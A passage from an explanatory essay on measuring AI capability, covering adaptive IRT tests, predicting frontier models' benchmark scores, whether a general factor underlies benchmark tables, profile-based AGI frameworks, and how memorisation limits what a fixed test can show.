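The study's 99 percent accuracy applies only to pairs that the program ranked. It called 51 percent of pairs ties, although only 26 percent were ties on the full data. On a benchmark about finding personal information in text, it called 61 percent of pairs ties when the true figure was 7 percent. An evaluator can therefore trust a definite result from this test but will often not get one. The 2 percent figure also excludes the work of calibration, which the savings offset only after an evaluator has tested about 70 models on the same dataset.

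Balkır and colleagues say that they aim to recover the full benchmark's ranking, and that whether the benchmark reflects the models' real capabilities is a separate question. Nearly all the evidence so far has the same limit, because it shows only that a short test can reproduce the result of a longer test of the same kind. The two checks that go further use similar benchmarks and open-ended questions, but they stay within the same subject, so System N could pass them too.

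### Systems stronger than those in the calibration data

Even the narrower result depends on which systems are being tested. Most of these experiments choose their test models at random from the same collection as the calibration models, so each test model has many close relatives among the calibration models. A developer testing a new flagship system may not have calibration models that resemble it so closely.

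Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared both situations. They tested 11 methods for predicting a full benchmark score from at most 50 items, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. In the first experiment, they calibrated the methods on a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the second, they calibrated on the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30 percent. The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

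| Method, with 50 items | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| IRT prediction from a selected subset | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| IRT prediction combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Prediction with a correction for its own errors | 3.3 | 4.0 |

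For similar models, a simple regression beat most of the more elaborate methods, including those that select items carefully. It uses earlier models' results to learn how answers to 50 random items predict the full score. Searching through 10,000 random samples for the best one improved it only slightly.

For stronger models, the same method had nearly three times the error of simply averaging the 50 answers. The regression had learned its weights entirely from lower-scoring models, and those weights did not work for stronger ones. Averaging a random sample doesn't use data from earlier models, so it worked equally well for strong models. The two IRT methods lost their advantage, but their accuracy did not fall as sharply as the regression's.

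Only one method beat the plain average in both experiments. It first predicts how the new model would answer every item, based on how earlier models answered. It then compares those predictions with the new model's real answers on the sampled items. If N is the number of items in the benchmark and n the number sampled, the estimate is

score on the sample + ((N − n)/N) × (average prediction for the other items − average prediction for the sample)

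Suppose a model answers 50 items sampled from a benchmark of 1,000 and gets 60 percent right. The predictions average 58 percent for the sample and 62 percent for the other 950 items, which suggests that the sample was harder than the rest. The estimate becomes 60 + 0.95 × 4 = 63.8 percent. If the predictions are uniformly too low, the error cancels out, because the formula uses only the difference between the two averages. Poor predictions therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The gain was small, however. With 200 items, the average error for stronger models was 2.0 points with or without the correction.

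Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each new model succeeded and failed on the same items as earlier models, beyond what their overall scores would predict. Nearly all the methods, again with the exception of the plain average, made larger errors on models with an unfamiliar pattern.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction from fewer items fails at the frontier, where evaluators most need it. Their results support this for regression. The results are weaker evidence against adaptive testing, because all 11 methods gave every model the same items, and the two IRT methods, the closest to adaptive testing, lost far less accuracy than regression did. The paper also claims that no method beats a plain random sample of twice the size, even for similar models. Its averages contradict this at the smallest size, where the average error was 2.9 points for regression with 50 items and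 3.3 points for a plain random sample of 100.

Adaptive tests still have trouble measuring frontier models, because calibration cannot rank items by difficulty if no earlier model solved them.

### Calibration with few models and many items

Exams for people usually have thousands of test-takers and a few hundred items. AI benchmarks often have far more items than models. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) took 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks and 12 models, selected the items with the highest Fisher information, and checked whether they ranked the models in the same order as the full set did.

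Random items mostly did better than informative ones. With 50 items the two were about equal, with a τ of 0.78 for informative items and 0.79 for random ones. With 200 items, τ fell to 0.53 for informative items and rose to 0.88 for random ones. Mandujano Reyes then averaged the information over the uncertainty in each item's difficulty. This raised τ for 200 items to 0.77, but the new rule still did not reliably beat random choice at any size.

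He attributes this to how the full ranking was produced. It came from the same fitted model that scored the subsets, so any reasonable subset could easily recover it. That explains why random items did so well, but not why the informative ones did worse with 200 items than with 50. The full ranking was also uncertain, since his analysis found that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models clearly differed in ability. Every model answered the same subset, so the study did not try a test that adapts to each model.

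*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the original version of the method to build smaller benchmarks that agreed more closely with an outside standard, people's preferences between models. Mandujano Reyes could not repeat that comparison because public rankings no longer list several of the older models.

Chance is probably part of the explanation. Suppose the answers to all 29,309 items were coin tosses, unrelated to ability. The 12 models could produce 4,096 patterns of right and wrong answers on each item. In 11 of those patterns, every model above some point in the ranking succeeds and every model below it fails. About 79 worthless items would therefore appear to separate strong models from weak ones perfectly, and a program that selects for high discrimination would choose them first. With 100 models, the chance of even one such item would be practically zero.

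Rivera and colleagues measured this effect in real data. They split their models at random into two halves and calibrated the items separately on each. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked their discrimination in the second. These items kept only 28 percent of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse, and 38 percent on HarmBench, a similar benchmark.

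The remedy was regularization, here a prior that makes extreme item values implausible unless the data strongly support them. Without it, an item that happens to divide the models perfectly has no finite discrimination estimate, because a steeper curve always fits better. With the prior, the top items kept 68 percent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76 percent on HarmBench, and the values of most other items hardly changed.

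The remaining loss matters for a short test. When item difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, the standard error is inversely proportional to discrimination. If the selected items really have 68 percent of their estimated discrimination, a reported standard error of 0.30 should be 0.44. At 28 percent it should be 1.07, which is no better than knowing only that a system belongs to the calibration population. These figures are rough because each half contained fewer models than an evaluator would normally use. Longer tests are less affected because the program must also select items with less inflated discrimination estimates.

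The choice of estimation method matters too. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmark data under 18,000 sets of conditions, using item values and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks. They compared four estimation methods, including marginal maximum likelihood and a neural network of the kind that Mandujano Reyes used. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled up could give unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

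Both conditions are common in AI evaluation. Models often cluster, with several versions from one developer close together and a gap before the next group. The HellaSwag result, based on 3,000 models, is therefore an unusually favourable case, and an evaluator who calibrates a new question bank on a few dozen models should not expect 41 items to perform as well.

### Newer models and unfamiliar families

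Several studies from 2026 test whether calibration carries over to systems unlike those it was based on. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family, whose internal design differs from that of most other models. The average error in ability was 0.091 for that family, only slightly higher than the 0.084 for a random selection of models. They then calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error was 0.126, which is 50% higher than for the random selection but still small on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. However, the later models were not necessarily stronger than the earlier ones, so this result does not establish that calibration carries over to more capable systems.

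Balkır and colleagues calibrated on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google and ranked three models from other developers. Their adaptive test reached an average τ of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for random items. The fixed set of discriminating items averaged 0.63, but it ranked the three models perfectly in five of the nine cases and roughly backwards in two, with no sign of the error in the output. Three models make only three pairs, so these averages are uncertain. They do suggest that an adaptive test ranks models from new developers better than a fixed set of items does.

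The most ambitious reply predicts results on benchmarks that the new model has not taken at all. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores of 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23 percent of the possible combinations had a score. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the rest by giving each model two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark two weights, v₁ and v₂. In essence, it looks for the values that best satisfy

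ln(s / (1 − s)) ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where s is the model's score as a fraction. A few known scores are enough to estimate a new model's two numbers, and the benchmarks' weights then give its other scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores at random, the median error was 4.6 percentage points.

The method was also tested on 27 newly released models, using five known scores per model and otherwise only data from before that model's release. The median error was 4.83 points, barely higher than with a random split of models, even though this test is much closer to a developer's real situation. This is good evidence that results for new models often follow the pattern of earlier ones.

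It answers the frontier problem only in part. Half of the predictions missed by more than 4.83 points, which can exceed the gap between competing models. The five known scores come from complete benchmarks, so the new model may have answered hundreds or thousands of items, far more than a short adaptive test would give it. A newly released model may also resemble one already in the data, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately predicted the performance of models that were all stronger than the ones they had learned from. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list having similar models available as one of the things that make a prediction reliable. They add that running a benchmark can still show what a prediction cannot, such as where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test data.

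For a system that is clearly stronger than the calibration models, an evaluator can get a dependable benchmark score by giving it random items and taking a plain average. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, scores from 100 random items differed from the full score by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and scores from 200 items by 2.0. This method takes several times as many items as the shortest adaptive tests, but it needs no calibration and does not assume that the new system resembles earlier ones.

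## Whether one score can stand for general capability

The general-factor claim holds only if systems that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, the pattern Spearman found among schoolchildren. Researchers now look for this pattern in tables of AI models' scores on different benchmarks.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

The statistician first rescales every column so that each benchmark has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. Suppose four benchmarks give these invented correlations:

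| | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Science | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Computer use | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The next step is to find the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. Here its weights are all 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 times the total of all sixteen entries, or 0.25 × 12 = 3. Each rescaled benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4, and the first principal component accounts for 75 percent of it. Statisticians usually treat this component as a general factor if all its weights are positive and no other component accounts for nearly as much variance.

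The next component, which accounts for 15 percent of the variance, adds the mathematics and science scores and subtracts the other two. A table can therefore have a strong general factor and still contain models that are clearly better at one half of the tests than at the other.

Real scores show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier figure of 66 percent for 591 models. In tests of people, one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent. The figures for models depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The 156-model study interprets its own result partly as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the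 same thing.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks (15, according to its notes on method) rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This small gap is good evidence for a common factor, because separate skills in mathematics and coding should have produced a larger one. But some pairs had only five models in common, too few for a reliable correlation.

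### Why models from different years agree so well

Newer models do better than older ones at almost everything, so a table that spans several years will show high correlations even between unrelated skills. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in each of five benchmarks. Suppose it accounts for 60 percent in two of them, and that the remaining variation in one correlates at w with the remaining variation in the other. The overall correlation is then

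r = 0.6 + 0.4w

Even if w is 0, the two benchmarks correlate at 0.6. When Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from the scores, the residuals still correlated at 0.71 on average. Putting w = 0.71 into the formula gives r = 0.88. For five benchmarks, that implies a first component of about 90 percent, which matches what he had found. With the trend removed, the first component still accounted for 77 percent of the variance, so the common factor is not just an effect of time.

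Evaluators usually want to compare a new system with its contemporaries, but the general factor may explain less of the variation among newer models. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among those from the next six months, and 64 percent among later ones. However, the last group has only four models, so the first component would account for at least 33 percent of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer calls the change suggestive.

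Model size may be another cause. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such tables is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The factor could still be real, since larger models may well be better at most things, but it is tied to one way of improving models, which is making them larger. A developer who raises a small model's score through intensive practice has improved it in a different way, so the old correlations may not apply.

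### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the common factor into a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying model, in which a system's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark replacing the item and the fraction correct replacing the chance of success. Because many systems have scores on several benchmarks, the fit can place two systems on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, which sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

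One number per model reproduces the data fairly well and is useful for ranking models released over several years. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variance. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Capability estimates accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks.

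Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture capability and that they used one for simplicity. Their prediction errors show some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

### Evidence for more than one dimension

The same specialisation appears in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. The second had positive weights on tasks in which a model operates a computer or acts over many steps, and negative weights on visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". This component was barely larger than one from random data would be, so it is weak evidence on its own.

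Multidimensional IRT allows for such differences by giving each test-taker several abilities. With two abilities, the chance of a correct answer is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where a₁ and a₂ are the weights the item gives to each ability and d sets its overall difficulty. In this form, a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in the other. A 2026 extension of the ECI uses four abilities, which its developers label fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. It predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. But scores existed for only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and without extra assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of axes. The data also included people, most of whom find abstract visual puzzles easy and specialist science questions nearly impossible,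 while many models are the other way round. Part of the case for four dimensions therefore comes from comparing models with people.

Hofmann and colleagues tried fitting one ability scale across all six of their benchmarks instead of a separate scale for each. A language model called Amber-6.7B got worse at TruthfulQA during training, yet its estimated ability on the joint scale rose, because the joint fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. An adaptive test makes this problem worse because it selects items with high discrimination, which on a joint scale are the ones that agree best with the other items. It would tend to skip the items that could reveal an exception. Within a single benchmark, however, adding two to five abilities brought no consistent improvement.

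### Whether the scale has real units

Even if one dimension is enough to rank systems, the distances between their scores may mean little. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure of AI capability has equal units as degrees Celsius do. On a benchmark with slope 1, the ECI formula treats a rise from 27 to 50 percent as one unit and a rise from 50 to 88 percent as two. Those distances come from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose by convention, and other curves could fit the scores just as well. If the shape of the curve is allowed to vary between benchmarks, the data establish only the order of the systems.

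Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that a stricter model can give real units, but only of success at answering the benchmark questions. How that success relates to general capability remains unknown. This seems right, but it affects some claims more than others. To say that System B is more capable than last year's best model, we only need scores that rank the systems correctly. We need equal units to say that System B has improved twice as fast as its predecessor, or that a standard error of 0.3 means the same precision at every ability level.

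Lewis also suggests that the mix of abilities the scale measures changes with difficulty. Many new benchmarks since 2024 have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, so progress in those fields may count for more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. He considers the evidence far from conclusive. If he is right, an adaptive test would be especially affected, because it gives a strong system mostly hard items, and a high θ would therefore reflect mathematics and coding more than a low θ would.

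### From a population to one new system

The general factor summarises how past models differed, and it is a poor guide to the breadth of a new model's abilities for two reasons.

Factor analysis and the ECI both rely on differences between models, so neither can detect an ability that all the models share or all of them lack, as the ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, points out. If every model in a table scored zero on remembering new information from one week to the next, that column would have no variance and no correlation with any other. The first component could account for 90 percent of the variance in the remaining columns even if all the models lacked an ability that matters for most jobs.

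Correlations between benchmark scores may also result from how developers choose to work. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one, a system prepared for only a few kinds of task would be good at only those.

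A variant of System N shows what a single score does with such a system. Suppose its developers trained it only on number series. Its ability is 3 on those and 0, the population average, on the other four kinds of item in the bank. All items have a = 1.5 and no guessing. An adaptive test gives items near the current estimate, so the estimate settles where the system gets half of them right. If number series make up a share s of the items, that happens where

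s σ(1.5(3 − θ)) + (1 − s) σ(1.5(0 − θ)) = 0.5

| Number series in a 40-item test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 2.56 |

If the test has equal shares of each item type, the system gets a middling score that hides its one real strength. If half the items are number series, it gets 1.5, the same score as the broadly capable System B. If the bank's most discriminating items are number series and nothing limits their use, it gets an outstanding score. Luck would move these estimates a little, but a longer test with the same mixture would give about the same results.

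Epoch AI acknowledges both kinds of error, saying that highly specialised models may score low on the ECI despite being very capable in their field, and that models optimised for particular benchmarks may score too high. The ECI requires results on at least four benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates a model's capability using results from one field at a time. A model might have an ECI of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Separate scores would expose the variant trained on number series, but not the original System N, which was trained on all five kinds of item and would do equally well on each.

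### Tests that report a profile

Researchers can also choose a list of abilities in advance and test each one, instead of deriving dimensions from a table of scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, from a leading theory of human intelligence and weights each at 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent in total and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A factor analysis of the two models would miss this gap because they share it.

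The total brings back some of the problems of a single score, because strong domains can offset a complete failure. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the ordinary average of the n domain scores s with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((1/n) Σ s^p)^(1/p)

The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. As p falls, low scores count for more. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-5's score from 58 percent (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24 percent, and GPT-4's from 27 percent to 7 percent.

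The idea is sound, but the result depends on how zero scores are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive value. If that value is one millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean on the published domain scores is about 15 percent, but if it is 1 percent, the mean would be about 39 percent. The ten separate scores are more informative than either figure.

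A more basic objection is that the ten domains come from studies of how people differ. Abilities that vary together in people may not vary together in machines, and machines may have or lack abilities that no test for people covers. Also, Hendrycks and colleagues provide a list of tasks that people can assess by hand, not a fixed dataset, so two evaluators may reach different scores.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these problems with a framework of ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, attention, learning and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others. For each faculty, evaluators would give the system several private tasks in different formats, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results.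 A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system would then receive a percentile for each faculty, but no overall score.

A percentile among people has a clearer meaning than a point on a scale set by other AI models, and it does not shift when developers release new models. But the framework is so far mostly a plan. Its published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests and that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. A low score in one faculty would show that a system falls short of human generality, but high scores in all ten would be weaker evidence that it has reached it, because the list may be incomplete.

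The ADeLe Team objects that both frameworks predict little about new tasks. Its own method rates how much each task demands of 18 abilities and compares those demands with a system's results. Its predictions for 15 models, on kinds of task left out of the fitting, ranked a solved item above a failed one 73 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This is evidence that an ability profile can help predict results on unfamiliar tasks, though the models date from 2025 or earlier.

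### What ten areas cost in questions

A profile that scores each ability separately needs enough items for every score. Measuring one ability with a standard error of 0.3 takes 20 to 45 items, so measuring ten takes 200 to 450. With four-option questions and a discrimination of a = 1, guessing raises the total to 750. If an evaluator spreads 40 items over ten areas, each area gets four. At a = 1 and without guessing, the standard error in each area is then 1.0, equal to the standard deviation of ability in the whole calibration population.

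Fewer items are enough if the evaluator only needs to know whether a system clears a minimum in each area. In the earlier example, a pass-or-fail test took about 11 items when the system was one point above the cut score, so ten areas would take about 110. But errors accumulate across areas. If a system only just deserves to pass all ten and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing each, it has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least one.

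Multidimensional IRT can also save items by using results in one area to help estimate ability in the others. If all ten abilities correlate at 0.68, Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in different categories, and nine are known exactly, the tenth needs 34 items at a = 1 instead of 41 with an ordinary prior. This modest saving relies on the assumption that the new system is as broadly capable as past ones, which is what the evaluator is trying to test. If a system had an ability of 2 in nine areas and 0 in the tenth, the model would predict about 1.9 in the tenth from the other nine. The estimate would still be roughly 1.4 after four items in that area, and about 0.5 after 34.

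## What a limited number of questions can rule out in principle

The evidence is a limited number of answers, whether the evaluator reports one score or ten. To support the transfer claim, which concerns tasks outside the test, the evaluator has to rule out that the system can answer questions like those on the test and do little else. Philosophers have long debated an extreme case, a machine that has stored a good reply to everything anyone could ask it.

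### A machine that looks up its replies

The debate began with the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that would pass any such test lasting up to an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers could in principle list every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by working out how one particular person would reply. After each message from the judge, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it.

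Block imagined a machine that would reply sensibly to whatever the judge typed. He held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every clever reply in advance. He concluded that behaviour alone cannot prove intelligence, and that how a system produces its behaviour also matters.

One objection is that the table would be far too large. Block considers an estimate that allows for 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His main answer is that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. He adds that the laws of nature might allow the machine, for example if matter somewhere can be divided without limit, or if programmers found tricks to shrink the table. An evaluator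 of AI systems, however, only needs to consider machines that can exist.

### From logical proof to statistical proof

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that passing a Turing test does not logically imply intelligence. He argues that it can still provide a slightly weaker kind of proof, which computer scientists call an interactive proof and which has a small, calculable chance of error.

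Suppose someone claims that two large networks of points and lines differ in structure, and a checker cannot verify this directly. The checker secretly picks one of the networks at random, scrambles the order of its points and asks which one it was. If the networks differ, a claimant who can recognise the difference always answers correctly. If they have the same structure, the scrambled copy gives no clue, and the claimant can only guess. A false claim therefore survives k rounds with probability 1 in 2^k, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. Bradford and Wollowski (1994) linked such proofs to the Turing test in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*. They noted that a questioner usually has time for only a small fraction of the reasonable questions, so the result is at best probabilistic.

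Shieber applies the idea to conversation by comparing a test with throwing darts at random at a black board that has a red patch of unknown size. If 75 of 100 darts hit the patch, it almost certainly covers more than half the board. Suppose, likewise, that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. The judge draws k conversations at random and passes the machine if it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. The chance of passing a machine that lacks the capacity is then less than

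e^(−k/16)

The chance of error is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 140 million for 300. The two thresholds are arbitrary, but whenever there is a gap between them, the chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of conversations, k.

A machine could still have this capacity because it had stored a large share of all possible conversations. Shieber rules this out with physics. He assumes that a bit of information needs a cube at least 10^−35 metres across, because any attempt to store it in less space would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. The accessible universe could then hold at most 10^184 bits, which he generously rounds up to 10^200. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of likely conversations of L characters is about 2^L. A table of them no longer fits into the universe when

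L > log₂(10^200) ≈ 664

Shieber rounds this to 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would rise only to about 4,000 characters. Real computers run out of space much sooner. One with 125 terabytes of storage, or 10^15 bits, could hold a table for only about 50 characters of free conversation. Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also accounts for communication time, and a summary of it, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the limit at a few seconds.

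Shieber's argument is a convincing answer to Block for any machine that an evaluator will meet. Shieber acknowledges that it does not show that a machine that passes is intelligent, only that Block's machine is no reason to reject the test. The calculation also assumes that the judge draws conversations at random from all possible ones, which no real judge does. Judges who keep to a few topics test a much smaller set of conversations, which a much smaller table could cover.

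McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether Block's table would lack intelligence. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to converse as she would. Software for speeding up programs often replaces a calculation with its precomputed result. In principle, it could precompute the program's reply to every message the judge might type first, then to every possible second message, and so on until the hour ended. The result would be equivalent to Block's table, although no programmer had thought of any of the replies. The program's behaviour stays the same throughout, and McDermott sees no step at which its intelligence could disappear. Anyone who would call the original program intelligent therefore cannot simply dismiss the table.

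McDermott's argument depends on the openly stated assumption that a program can model a mind. The lack of a clear point at which intelligence disappears is also weak evidence that it never does, since a heap of sand has no clear point at which it stops being a heap. But McDermott does show that looking up answers is not in itself a sign of incompetence. Block's full table could converse sensibly on any subject for an hour, which is far more than System N can do. The problem for the transfer claim is a much smaller table that covers only the test.

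### A fixed bank needs one stored answer per item

Shieber's calculation works because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with the number of turns. Suppose a judge can choose from 1,000 messages at each turn, and the right reply depends on everything that came before. A table covering three turns then needs 1,000 + 1,000² + 1,000³ replies, or about a billion, and each further turn multiplies that number by about 1,000.

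A system that stored the correct answers to all 5,600 HellaSwag items could answer every question correctly in any adaptive test drawn from them. An adaptive test chooses each item based on the earlier answers, and a 41-item test could follow about 4 × 10^153 different sequences, but the correct answer to an item is the same whichever items came before it. Each item has four options, so the stored answers would take up 1,400 bytes. A 64-bit fingerprint of each question, which the system could use to recognise it, would add about 45 kilobytes.

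If a test draws on a fixed bank of N separate items, N stored answers are enough to get every item right, however many routes the test can take. Choosing items adaptively therefore doesn't protect against memorisation by itself, and neither does drawing more items from the same bank. Adaptive choice may even make memorisation easier, because strong systems get mostly difficult items and a developer who wanted a high score could concentrate on those.

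Sanghi and Dowe noticed the same weakness in IQ tests. The questions take little or no account of earlier answers, whereas a judge in a Turing test can build on what the machine has just said. They saw this as the main reason a computer program can pass an IQ test more easily than a Turing test.

When an evaluator bases later questions on earlier replies, the number of answers that would have to be stored in advance multiplies again. For example, the evaluator could ask a system to design a database, then change one requirement and ask which parts of the design no longer work. The right answer depends on that design, so no single stored answer to the follow-up question would always be correct.

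But the number of possible conversations overstates how much a system needs to store. In one of McDermott's examples, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A pure lookup table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given, while a program that can save a name and repeat it later needs only one. McDermott does not allow such shortcuts in Block's machine because he wants to discuss a true table, but a developer can use them.

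### A short program can solve a whole family of puzzles

The same kind of shortcut works for test items. If a number series rises in equal steps, such as 7, 10, 13, 16, and the first number and the step can each be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, there are a million such series. A system can continue all of them with one rule, which is to add the difference between the last two numbers to the last number. An evaluator who drew 50 of these items at random would soon expose a system that had stored only a small share of the answers. But a system that used the rule would get all 50 right, even if it could do nothing else.

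The program by Sanghi and Dowe shows how far a few such rules can go on real tests. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, an undergraduate wrote it in about a quarter of a semester. Its roughly 960 lines of code covered only two families of question. It completed words using a list of 25,143 words, and it continued series, including those with equal steps, those with equal ratios, and those in which each number is the sum of the previous two.

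Even so, it averaged 96 on the twelve IQ tests. On the eight from the psychologist Hans Eysenck, it scored between 95 and 112.5, with an average of 105.5. On the other four it scored 108, 84, 60 and 59. The Eysenck scores agreed because the tests contained similar questions. An evaluator who had used only those tests might have taken eight fairly consistent results, most of them above the human average, as evidence of general ability.

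The program also did well on the C-test, a set of series problems whose difficulty is calculated from the length of the shortest program that could generate each series. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that it solved some of the problems rated as complex and scored slightly higher overall than people did. A narrow program therefore succeeded even though the problems' difficulty was measured precisely.

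The program is tiny, so it easily meets Shieber's storage limit. It would fail his test because he draws the questions from all possible conversations, and few of those consist of number series. His argument depends on both the storage limit and the wide range of questions. An evaluator who adopts only the storage limit can rule out a lookup table but learns nothing about how broad a system's abilities are.

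### What 50 correct answers establish

How much a sample reveals about the questions left out can be calculated without IRT. Suppose an evaluator draws n items at random from a large population, and the system would get a share ε of that population wrong. The chance that it answers all n sampled items correctly is

(1 − ε)^n

If this chance is below 5 percent, a perfect result would be surprising, and the evaluator can reject that error rate with 95 percent confidence. The highest error rate that a perfect result does not exclude is therefore

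ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system correctly answers all 50 randomly chosen items, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 6 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058).

| Random items, all answered correctly | Highest error rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single wrong answer among the 50 raises the limit to 9.1 percent. Guessing also weakens the result. With four options, a system that guesses blindly on the items it doesn't know will get a quarter of them right on average, so an error rate of 5.8 percent would mean that it didn't know the answers to 7.8 percent of the items.

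The bound requires no calibration data, earlier models or assumptions about the system. It holds whether the system reasons, follows a few rules or looks everything up, but only for the population from which the evaluator drew the items. If System N correctly answers 50 random items from its bank of five familiar kinds, the evaluator can conclude that it would get at least 94 percent of that bank right, but can't conclude anything about how it would handle insurance claims.

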